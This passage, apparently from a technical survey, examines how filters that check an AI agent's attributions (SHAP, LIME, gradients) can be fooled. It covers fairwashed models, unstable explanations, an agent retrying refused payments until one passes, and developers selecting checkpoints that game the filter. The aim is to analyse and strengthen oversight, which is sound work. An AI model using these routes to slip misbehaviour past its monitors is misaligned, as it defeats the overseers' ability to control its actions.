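Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this into a general result. They take all the models in some class that give the same output as f at x, then keep only those that also have the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first. Complexity here means how well the models in a set can fit random labels. This is close to a definition of room, since the second set contains every model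 that a filter couldn't distinguish from f at this input.

Gradients are not informative by this standard if all we know is that the model is differentiable, and SHAP values are not informative if all we know is that the model is a decision tree. Both explanations rule out some models, but the remaining models can do nearly everything the original set could.

The same paper proves that explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative for models whose slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP values are informative for decision trees known to be shallow. Alternatively, the explanation can include more information, such as a guarantee that it also holds throughout a region around x. So how much behaviour can vary under the same explanation depends partly on what the filter's designers know about the agent before they look at any explanation. They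 usually know little of this kind about a language model that reads arbitrary web pages.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise learning about a complex model by stating a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether the applicant at 0.75 would benefit from saving more, you can run the model at 0.85 and compare the results. Broad questions can take many more runs. Testing every combination of changes to 10 features takes 1,024 runs, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

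That would be hard to justify for every payment an assistant makes. But many filters are meant to check something much narrower, such as whether the assistant would still make the payment if one particular web page were missing. Checking this takes one extra run, or a few if the assistant's choices are partly random. So although the theorem is a strong argument against treating an all-purpose attribution as the answer to a specific question, it is only a weak argument against checking an agent's reasons at all.

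### Inputs that never occur in use

A second source of room is the off-distribution queries that LIME and SHAP make. To compute SHAP's v(S), something has to fill in for the features outside S, because a model can't usually run with features missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main ways to do it:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version keeps the values of the features in S and takes the rest from other people's records, whether or not they fit together. It may combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's thirty years of employment. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with those of the features in S. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

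Most software uses the marginal version because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. This is also the version the impossibility theorem applies to. The conditional version uses only realistic inputs, but it can credit a feature the model ignores. If a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is always an exact copy of it, each gets half the attribution. A filter meant to block the use of gender could then reject a screener that never uses it, only because the screener uses a feature correlated with gender.

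LIME has a similar problem with text. It removes random words, and *LIME-LLM* (2026), which proposes filling the gaps with fluent wording, points out that the results are often ungrammatical and far from real data. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) examined how a model handles such text. They trained a language model on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient with kidney stones would stay longer than the median. Then they wrote a short, plausible note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and had LIME generate 500 variants of it.

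The model gave 86 of these variants (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One of them began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain" and got 0.778. That score has some basis, since the fragment still mentions diabetes and a chronic disease. LIME's explanations were also informative, since deleting the one or two words it ranked highest in each of 20 real summaries usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence. The experiment establishes that a model can give confident answers to broken text that no doctor would write, and that LIME builds its explanation from those answers.

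An agent's behaviour in use depends only on how it responds to inputs that occur in use, while its attributions depend partly on how it responds to artificial inputs that don't. A biased policy can therefore have the same explanations as an unbiased one if the two respond alike to the artificial inputs.

A model can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for all the real data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give an example with two features in which all the real data lie on a ring. The model's output varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it, because marginal SHAP also uses the model's values off the ring, and these cancel the dependence. In the savings model f, the SHAP value was zero for only one kind of applicant, and in the hiring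 model it was zero for half of them. In the ring example, a filter that required a zero contribution from the first feature would approve every action the model took.

The same paper proves that such a feature can be detected by computing SHAP values at enough points. These points are all the combinations that arise when each feature takes its usual values independently of the others, and they include all the real inputs. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every one of these points, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature at any of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend this result to SHAP values that are small on average rather than exactly zero. For one particular rule, this kind of proof would show that there is no room. But it requires checking the whole policy, including on many inputs that will never come up, so the guarantee doesn't cover a filter that computes SHAP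 values only for the actions an agent proposes.

Gradients have the same weakness, even though computing them doesn't require artificial inputs. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are input features. A photograph may have a million pixels, but changing them at random almost always produces noise rather than another photograph. Training determines the model's gradient along the directions in which real data vary, but not along the others.

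Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier and almost any desired set of gradient explanations, a second classifier exists that gives identical outputs on all real data and has nearly the desired explanations. If the data vary in d directions and the input has D features, the mean squared error between the actual and desired explanations is at most d/D, on a scale where each entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With 10 directions and 1,000 features, the error is at most 0.01.

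However, the error is an average over all features. A filter usually checks only one or a few, and the bound allows the remaining error to be concentrated on those. The theorem therefore shows that the explanation as a whole can look like almost anything, which matters a great deal if a person reviews a heat map, but it gives a weaker guarantee for a rule about a single named feature.

### Biased models with innocuous explanations

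Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested this on three data sets. They took models that decided only on one sensitive feature and built versions meant to hide this from LIME or SHAP. The first data set, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and their risk of reoffending. The other two cover crime rates in 1,994 American communities and the credit risk of 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often a harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the top feature in the explanation, and how often the version built against SHAP made the same decision as the original biased model.

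| Data set | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decision as the original (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the original, and their explanations were almost always innocuous. The result was less complete under SHAP. On the crime data, SHAP's explanations were innocuous every time, but the model's decisions differed from the original's in a quarter of cases. In a second variant of the experiment, the sensitive feature stopped being ranked as most important in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data.

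Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, the requirement that SHAP's contributions add up to a fixed total. When no single harmless feature can account for the whole total, the contributions tend to spread over several features. Completeness therefore made SHAP somewhat harder to fool here, though it also exposes SHAP to the impossibility theorem.

Whether a manipulated explanation passes depends on the filter's rule as well as the explanation method. In an example from COMPAS, race was no longer the top feature after the manipulation, but it still had a visible SHAP value. A filter that only requires some other feature to contribute more than race would have approved that decision, while a filter with τ close to zero might have blocked it. Success against one method also didn't always carry over to the other. The models that hid their bias from LIME didn't hide it from SHAP,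 so a policy that can game one filter may not be able to game another.

These results, like the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built, show that different behaviour can carry the same explanation, but they don't show that training would lead an agent to such behaviour. Slack and colleagues built their models with a particular explanation method in mind, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their ring example by solving an optimization problem, and the proofs use functions chosen to show the result. Ordinary training doesn't reward any particular response to inputs that never occur, so it doesn't favour responses that hide a feature. This changes if the filter's verdicts feed back into training, because the responses to artificial inputs then affect the agent's reward.

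## Unstable attributions and repeated tries

The impossibility theorem proves that different models can share an explanation. A single model can also give almost the same output for two nearly identical inputs but have very different explanations for them. A filter that relies on those explanations may block an action, then approve it after a small change to the input. An agent that gets several tries can benefit from this even if nobody trains it on the filter's verdicts.

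### How an explanation can jump

Suppose an assistant scores a payment by the stronger of two signals, the support from the user's request (a) and the support from a web page (b):

score = max(a, b)

With a = 0.70 and b = 0.69, the score is 0.70. A tiny increase in a would raise the score but a tiny increase in b would not, so the gradient is 1 for the request and 0 for the page. If b rises to 0.71, the score rises only to 0.71, but the gradient becomes 0 for the request and 1 for the page. The request's share of the attribution drops from 100% to 0%, so a filter that requires at least half to come from the request goes from approving the action to rejecting it.

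Integrated gradients doesn't help here. If the baseline sets both signals to zero, the larger signal stays larger along the whole path and again gets all the attribution. Shapley values are much steadier. The request's share falls only from 50.7% to 49.3%, which still crosses a limit of exactly half, but both payments would pass with a limit of 40%.

Many neural networks contain thousands of switches like this one. Their ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum above equals b + ReLU(a − b). A network built from such units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. Its output is continuous, but its gradient jumps at the borders between pieces.

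Networks without sharp corners can have a similar problem if they curve strongly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, approximate the effect of a small input change δ on the gradient:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H δ

Here H is the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives. It is zero for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. For the simplest nonlinear model, f(x) = q(w · x), every gradient score changes by the same relative amount:

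(w · δ) · q″(w · x) / q′(w · x)

If the weight vector w has length 1 and entries of equal size, and each of the d inputs moves by ε in the worst direction, then w · δ = ε√d. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 makes the effect ten times larger, although no single input moves any further. All the scores in this model change by the same factor, so a filter that compares shares would not detect the change, while one with a fixed limit might. In deeper networks, the scores can change by different factors, so their shares can change too.

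Ghorbani and colleagues measured the effect on 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same, but for all three methods they tried, including integrated gradients, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. But the overall shape of the maps stayed roughly the same, so a filter that adds up the scores of a whole passage or region should be steadier than one that ranks single pixels.

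Deliberate changes can have far larger effects. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Barely visible changes to a picture made its explanation closely resemble that of an unrelated picture. The classification never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

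Their account of why this is possible starts from the set of all inputs that give the same output. These inputs form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but if the surface bends sharply, the gradient soon points somewhere else. Write n(p) for the gradient at p scaled to length 1, λ for the strongest curvature nearby, and d(p, q) for the shortest distance between p and q along the surface. Then

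‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

At the corners of a ReLU network the curvature is infinite, so the bound allows any change at all.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that this sensitivity really does differ. For a filter, though, sensitivity to an infinitesimal change is a poor proxy for the reason behind an action.

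### Steadier explanations and what they cost

Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a copy of the network with its corners smoothed. Their bound then shrinks in proportion to the smoothing, and in their experiments smoothing largely restored the original explanations. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed copy, but with less success. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input.

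Researchers have recently tried to make the network itself less curved. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training with a higher learning rate, which means larger steps, achieves much of this. Large steps keep training away from solutions where a small change in the weights has a large effect, and they prove, under some assumptions, that this also limits curvature with respect to the input. Their sensitivity score is the largest distance that a small input change can create between two explanations scaled to length 1. It runs from 0 to 2, and a lower score means steadier explanations. They compared ResNet50, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on pictures from ten classes.

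| Method | ResNet50 sensitivity | ResNet50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Higher learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Smoothing after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

For ResNet50, the higher learning rate cut the largest change in the gradient's direction from about 36 degrees to about 6. The penalty did equally well but made training about four times slower. Smoothing after training made the explanations perfectly steady, but the network they explained classified no better than chance.

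These gains may not extend to language-model agents, which matter most here. These agents are usually transformers, which people often explain with attention maps that show how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the techniques often failed to stabilize attention maps and sometimes made them less stable. The weights must add up to 1, and a higher learning rate lets the model concentrate them on fewer parts of the input, so they can shift more. The experiments also used small image data sets and networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about a large pretrained language model.

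A different approach changes the explanation method and leaves the network alone. Integrated gradients already averages over a path, but much of the noise survives the averaging. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each change in output along the path among the features with these weights:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / T)

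Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. A higher T makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the gradients. Across eleven image networks, the resulting explanations were on average about 47 times more stable than those of the next-best method, and about as good at ranking the pixels that mattered.

But T can't be raised indefinitely, because every weight approaches 1/N as T grows, where N is the number of features. With 1,000 features, each weight would approach 0.1% of the total whatever the model did, and a filter that allowed gender a share of up to 1% would approve every decision. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable even if it ignores the model.

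### Tests on game-playing agents

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied agents that learned to play Atari video games. Researchers often explain such agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choices. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence.

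The researchers then tested claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The saliency map of a trained agent highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. The pattern also changed when the researchers mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The highlight depended at least partly on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent had a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

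In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the agent's saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes lowered the agent's rewards, by different amounts, but the pattern of highlighting on the score over time stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it revealed almost nothing about how the agent would behave if the score changed.

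The last claim was that the agent watched for enemies that came close. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, they found no meaningful link between distance and saliency, with correlations for the five enemies all between −0.063 and 0.039. Enemies near the player had only seemed to light up more on the saliency map. A human reviewer who approved the agent's moves because it "was watching the nearby enemy" would have relied on a pattern that the measurements didn't support.

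Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They studied two games with one standard training method, so other agents might give better results. But a filter has to use the explanation as confirmation, since nobody runs a further experiment before the action goes through.

### What a filter loses to repeated tries

Suppose a filter approves a certain bad action with probability p, because the explanation happens to come out well. If the agent may try n times, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

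1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2% and n = 50, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 64%. For p = 0.1%, it is 5% after 50 tries and 50% after 693. These values of p are only illustrations, since the experiments on pictures don't show how often an unstable explanation would let a bad payment through.

The agent doesn't need to know anything about the filter. It may treat a refusal like any other error and try again with slightly different wording. Such retries can satisfy the premise of reach without any training. Persistence is harder to satisfy. At p = 2%, an agent needs 50 attempts on average, which leaves a conspicuous row of refusals in the log.

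The formula applies only if the tries are independent. If the explanation method always gives the same result for the same input, and the agent resubmits the same action in the same state, 50 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Real cases will often fall between full independence and exact repetition. Suppose half of all bad actions never pass and the other half pass 4% of the time. The average pass rate is still 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen bad action passes within 50 tries falls from 64% to 44%.

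But when errors are correlated, the same 2% of bad actions may always pass, and an agent that discovers one of them can repeat it as often as it likes. If the agent also uses each verdict to decide what to change next, its tries are no longer random, and the formula can greatly underestimate its chance of getting a bad action through. Ghorbani and colleagues found in experiments that deliberately chosen changes distorted explanations much more than random changes of the same size.

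A limit on retries reduces n. With three tries at p = 2%, the chance of at least one pass is 5.9%. The limit has to cover every way the agent can try again, including new sessions and other copies of the same agent. Since the chance can never exceed n times p, a designer can keep it below 1% over 50 tries by keeping p at or below 0.02%.

The filter can also store its verdict and reuse it whenever the agent proposes the same action again. Then n is the number of different actions rather than the number of attempts. This works only if an action with trivial changes still counts as the same action, so the filter should match actions by what they do, not by how they are worded. For example, a refusal might cover all payments to the same account until a person reviews it.

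Fixed verdicts block more good actions by honest agents. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of good actions and its errors are independent from one try to the next, allowing three tries would leave only 0.1% of good actions blocked. With fixed verdicts, all 10% stay blocked until somebody steps in.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The other option is to lower p, and whether averaging can do this depends on the kind of error. Some error is random. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same picture can highlight different areas. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) illustrate this problem, then explain several noisy copies of an input and average the middle scores. With ten copies, this roughly halved the variation in one sampling method's explanations, from 0.116 to about 0.05. The variance shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the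 number of copies.

Their statistical test could also serve as a filter rule. If a forbidden feature's median score is above the limit, each sampled score has at most a 50% chance of falling below the limit. A filter that requires five independent low scores would therefore pass the action at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. Over 50 independent tries, however, the chance of at least one pass could reach 80%. Requiring ten low scores reduces the maximum chance to about 0.1% for one try and 5% for 50.

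Fixing LIME's random seed would make its explanations repeatable but no more accurate, because the error would remain but stop varying between runs.

Repeating a measurement does not remove its systematic error. In attributions, this error can come from the choice of baseline or the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, a disagreement that more runs of each method would not resolve.

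Suppose a web page's true contribution to a payment's score is 0.5, the limit is 0.2, and the measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The payment passes 2.3% of the time. Averaging four measurements cuts this to 0.003%. Now suppose the method also underestimates the page's contribution by 0.4 every time. A single measurement then lets the payment pass 75% of the time, and averaging four raises this to 91%. Averaging reduces the random error but not the underestimate, so fewer results exceed the limit and block the payment.

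In an experiment on two publicly available reward models of about 8 billion parameters, Nadaf (2026, *reward-lens*) found what looks like a large systematic error. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores as the reward in training. In both models, the final score is the sum of contributions from 64 internal components plus a small remainder, so a simple linear attribution can split it exactly. Nadaf then measured each component's actual effect by replacing its activity on a good answer with its activity on a worse one and recomputing the score.

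The components' ranking by attribution did not match their ranking by causal importance. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, and the highest of the six results was 0.125. In one comparison, three components at the end of the network had the largest attributed contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but replacing them changed almost nothing. The largest measured effects came from components at the beginning (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). Nadaf explains this by redundancy, since other pathways can make up for a late component, but everything that follows depends on the early ones.

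The attributions themselves were very consistent. Across answers of different kinds, the last of these late components was among the top ten for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. The people running a filter could easily have mistaken that consistency for reliability. The causal comparison is much weaker evidence, because it used only three pairs of answers per model and tested internal components rather than parts of the input. It was also slow. Replacing all 64 components in turn took about 30 minutes, while attribution took about 10 seconds per pair. But each replacement took less than half a minute, so a filter that needed to check only one component could test it directly.

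## Fairwashing, or choosing the explanation or model that passes

The second premise of the case for gaming, reach, is that optimization pressure can find a policy that passes the filter and still misbehaves. In the simplest form of this pressure, someone produces many candidates, looks at their explanations and keeps one that passes, without any training on the filter's verdicts.

The choice may be between different explanations of one model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that prefers applicants from one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that someone from a different group would have received the loan, or that the applicant would have received it with twice the income. The bank hides its preference by giving the second explanation, even if that explanation is less plausible. The choice may also be between different models, which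 is closer to the choice an agent's developer makes.

### A fairer-looking copy of an unfair model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced the term for promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. They imagined a company whose customers complain of unfair treatment and demand to know how it decides. Its real model is too complex to read, so the company presents a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that imitates the model. Two numbers describe such a copy:

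fidelity = share of people for whom the copy and the model make the same decision

unfairness = | P(favourable decision | group 1) − P(favourable decision | group 0) |

The researchers searched for rule lists that scored well on both fidelity and fairness. For each data set, they tried 12 settings with different weights on fairness and simplicity, and generated 50 lists per setting. Among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

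On American census records, the real model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The list chosen as its copy agreed with it for 90.8% of people, but the gap between men and women was 0.058 in the copy and 0.13 in the model. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the copy agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases, and the racial gap was 0.080 in the copy and 0.17 in the model. When the researchers used an auditing tool to rank features by importance, gender came second in the real income model and last in its copy, and race fell from 5th to 13th place on COMPAS. A filter that checked only the copy could have approved the real model even though it hadn't changed.

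Explaining one decision at a time gave the company even more freedom, because the copy had to match the model for only one person. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose group of similar people in the data showed a gender gap. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found a rule list for each woman that reproduced her rejection and showed no gender gap within that group. Requiring an explanation of a single action to reproduce that action therefore rules out very little.

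An agreement rate of 74.8% might make an auditor suspicious, but a later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), achieved higher rates. It used four data sets, several kinds of real model and four measures of unfairness. The copies were logistic regressions, simple models that add up weighted features. Copies less than half as unfair as the real model agreed with it in over 92% of cases on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card defaults. Copies made to look fair matched the real model nearly as well as copies built for fidelity alone. The credit card result is less impressive than it sounds, since those models had unfairness gaps of at most 0.04 to begin with.

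The copies were tailored to one group of complainants, but their fidelity and apparent fairness stayed about the same when the researchers tested them on people who had played no part in the search. Many copies also worked as explanations of a different model. On the census data, one copy that agreed with a neural network in 95% of cases agreed with three other models in 93% to 95%. An auditor who checks only fidelity, even on new people or after a model update, would miss most of these manipulated explanations.

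### Many equally good models

An explanation filter normally fixes the explanation method in advance, so the developer can't swap in a more convenient explanation. But the developer can still choose the model. For most tasks there are many models of nearly equal accuracy that work differently, and researchers call them a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define it as

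R = { h : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε }

Here M measures performance, h₀ is the best model found, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is right 90% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every available model that is right at least 89% of the time. One of these may reject an applicant mainly because of income, and another mainly because of credit history.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied how easily someone could search this set for a desired explanation. They named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a statistically significant result. On each of 23 data sets, they trained a standard model and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then ran an automated machine-learning (AutoML) package for an hour. The package tried many kinds of model and settings, optimizing only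 for accuracy, and the researchers looked at the explanations afterwards.

They counted the models that were more accurate than the standard one but in which the standard model's top feature was no longer among the three most important. They found none on about a third of the data sets, while on a similar share almost every more accurate model met this condition. Even the direction of an effect could change. On a heart disease data set, some more accurate models made greater height appear to lower the risk, an effect the standard model did not show.

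This matters for reach because ordinary training produced the candidate models. Nobody had trained them to hide anything, and a person only had to choose among them. A search that optimized accuracy and explanation together was faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 data sets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. But when the researchers ran longer searches on the four most important features of each data set, 92 in total, they found no suitable model for 20 of the features in 12 hours.

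Whether a search succeeds depends largely on how strongly the features depend on each other. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions on all real data, but SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to x₁ and the second's entirely to x₂. Sharma and colleagues conclude from simulations that if all features were independent, nobody could shift the attributions without changing the accuracy. They don't prove this, and in real data few sensitive features are independent of all the others.

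The example also shows why X-hacking isn't always gaming, since the second model really does ignore x₁. As with the screener that switched from gender to part-time work, whether choosing it is gaming depends on whether x₂ is a sound reason in itself or merely stands in for x₁. The experiments measured accuracy and SHAP values but didn't test how the chosen models behaved when the targeted feature changed. They are strong evidence that selecting among models can produce a desired explanation, but weaker evidence that the selected model still does what a filter was meant to prevent.

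How much choice a developer has may also depend on the software. Woźnica and colleagues compared two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with yes/no outcomes. For each package they computed a score for what they call explanation hackability:

XHack = 1 − max over features f of (share of near-best models that rank f among their k most important)

A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is among the top k in only 40% of the models. With a small tolerance, AutoGluon scored close to zero on most data sets. H2O's scores were markedly higher and more varied, and the difference remained at larger tolerances. AutoGluon produced more near-best models than H2O, but their most important features were more alike, so the size of the Rashomon set is a poor guide to the risk.

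Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The researchers limited H2O to 20 models because of memory problems, and they didn't measure importance in the same way for every kind of model. A score of zero also doesn't rule out manipulation, although they interpret it that way, because the score depends only on the feature with the most agreement. If income is among the top three features in every near-best model, the XHack score is zero, even if gender is among the top three in only half of them. A filter's designer needs to know the share of near-best models in which the forbidden feature drops below the filter's limit.

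### What an auditor can detect

An obvious way to catch a fairwashed copy is to check whether it looks fairer than the real model. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, prove that this can't work on its own, because an honest but imperfect copy usually looks fairer too. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The copy approves 90% of the people the model approves and 10% of those it refuses, in both groups. It therefore approves 50% of group A and 34% of group B, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general, when the copy's error rates are the same in both groups,

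apparent gap = real gap × (T − F)

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the copy also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the copy approves. The two gaps are equal only if the copy is perfect or the model is already fair.

Deliberate fairwashing leaves a different trace because the copy has to make errors at different rates in the two groups. In the example, let T be 86% and F 2% in group A, and T 100% and F 20% in group B. The copy now approves 44% of each group, so it looks fair. If the groups are equally large, its overall fidelity has fallen only from 90% to 89%. An auditor would hardly notice that drop, but the error rates in the two groups clearly differ. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and raises an alarm when it exceeds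 a chosen threshold.

Their analysis assumes yes/no decisions, two groups, and the difference in approval rates as the measure of unfairness. The auditor must know the real model's decisions about the complainants and be able to query the copy. A company that knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold. On COMPAS, one model had a racial gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a high-fidelity copy with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest high-fidelity copy it could present still had a gap of 0.107, so the company could hide only half of the real gap. But even lightly fairwashed copies scored about 0.10 on average in a similar setting, so a threshold that strict would also flag many nearly honest explanations.

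This detector relies on seeing the real decisions, but a company might give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) ask whether an auditor can catch this by knowing roughly what a good model would answer. Their first theorem shows that if the company knows which models the auditor would find plausible, and at least one of them is fair, it can answer as that model would and appear both fair and honest. The theorem assumes that the company recognizes the audit queries and sees all of them before it answers.

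The auditor therefore has to keep the knowledge private, for example by collecting a secret set of cases with known correct answers. The company then doesn't know what the auditor expects, so its best strategy is to look fair while changing as few answers as possible. The auditor raises an alarm if the company's answers differ from the correct ones by more than a tolerance, τ. The chance of detection depends on τ and on δ, the distance from the correct answers to the nearest perfectly fair set. If δ = 0, the chance is zero, because making the answers fairer doesn't push them outside the range the auditor accepts. If δ = τ, detection is certain. To calculate the chance in between, the researchers assume that an honest model always stays within the tolerance and that all plausible models are equally likely.

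In the experiments, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000 prevented this in only one of four tests, recognizing smiles in photographs. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor could set a tight tolerance. In the other three tests, the company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor checked 5,000 cases.

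A company can also answer the audit truthfully and then deploy another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate the least damage that an auditor must then expect. The new model has to agree with the audited one on every case that the auditor checked, but may differ anywhere else. Let B be the number of checked cases, s_max the size of the larger group, and N the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap. The company can always increase the gap by at least

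(N − B) / s_max

or by nothing if B is larger than N. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the audited model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. The company can widen the gap by approving the 400 people refused in the first group and refusing the 500 approved in the second, so N = 900. If the auditor checks the 100 most useful cases, the company can still widen the gap by 800 / 1,000, or 80 points, from 10 to 90. To limit the increase to 10 points, the auditor would have to check 800 of the 2,000 people.

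The bound is exact when the groups are equally large, but it assumes that the company can deploy any model and is audited only once. Real models can't change each answer independently. In the experiments, the increases were well below the bound, and with logistic regression on COMPAS, very little manipulation was possible once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. Large neural networks can memorize arbitrary answers, so the bound may be more relevant to them.

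Even honest answers can mislead if the company chooses which cases the auditor sees. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019) shows how a decision-maker can select a subset that looks fair and is hard to distinguish statistically from the full data. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues study checks for a supervisor who can obtain all the data. For example, the supervisor can draw many random samples of the same size and see whether the submitted sample is unusually far from the full data. The supervisor could avoid the problem by drawing the audit sample themselves.

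### Choosing between versions of an agent

An agent's developer may do much the same thing as the X-hacking experiments without wanting to deceive anybody. Training usually leaves a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages. If several training runs produce checkpoints that fail the filter and one produces a checkpoint that passes, the natural choice is to deploy that one.

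The result of this choice depends on which checkpoints are available. Suppose there are 100, and the filter passes all those that don't rely on a forbidden feature and 5% of those that do. If 80 rely on it, 24 checkpoints pass and 4 of them (17%) are gaming the filter. If all 100 rely on it, 5 pass and all of them are gaming it. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases. In the first case, if the forbidden feature improves the task score and the developer picks the passing checkpoint with the best score, that checkpoint is likely to be one of the 4. These numbers are illustrative and apply to choosing between whole policies, not to an agent's repeated tries at one action.

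Running the same filter again on the same test cases would not expose the problem, since the developer has already selected for passing it. A check that played no part in the selection would be more useful. It also helps to record how many checkpoints the developer tried. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer train many models in the same way and see where the reported explanation falls among theirs. An extreme value warrants a closer look but isn't proof, because the only checkpoint with accurate explanations among 100 would look extreme too.

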